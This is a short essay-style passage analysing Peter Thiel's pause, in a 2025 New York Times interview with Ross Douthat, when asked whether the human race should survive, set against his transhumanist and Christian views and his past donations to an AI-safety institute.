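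In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Peter Thiel for The New York Times. While they were discussing whether people in AI wanted to create a successor species or merge with machines, Douthat said he assumed Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated and said he didn't know. Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, and Thiel said the question contained many others. Douthat then asked, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel answered, "Yes."

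Thiel immediately added that he also wanted radical solutions to humanity's problems, and described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one. He complained that this didn't go far enough, because Christianity asks people to transform the soul as well. Thiel is a Christian, so the charge that transhumanism is a substitute for religion fits him badly.

Much of the commentary focused on his pause when asked whether humanity should survive. Some listeners found it chilling that he didn't say yes at once, which was reasonable, since a decent person might be expected to. His explanation suggests that he was wondering whether people with immortal bodies would still count as the human race. He gave it after Douthat had pointed out how bad the hesitation sounded, which weakens it a little, but it is consistent with what he had been saying for sixteen years. He also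 hates the thought of dying, which makes him unlikely to support a plan in which everybody dies.

Thiel's donations are better evidence of his views than a few seconds of silence. He gave more than a million dollars to the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, which works to keep superintelligent AI from harming people. He has since become very critical of Yudkowsky's pessimism, so the donations don't settle what he thinks now.

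Douthat's question combined the death of humanity with its transformation, two things transhumanists need to keep apart. He would have learned more by asking Thiel what should happen to people who don't want to be transformed.
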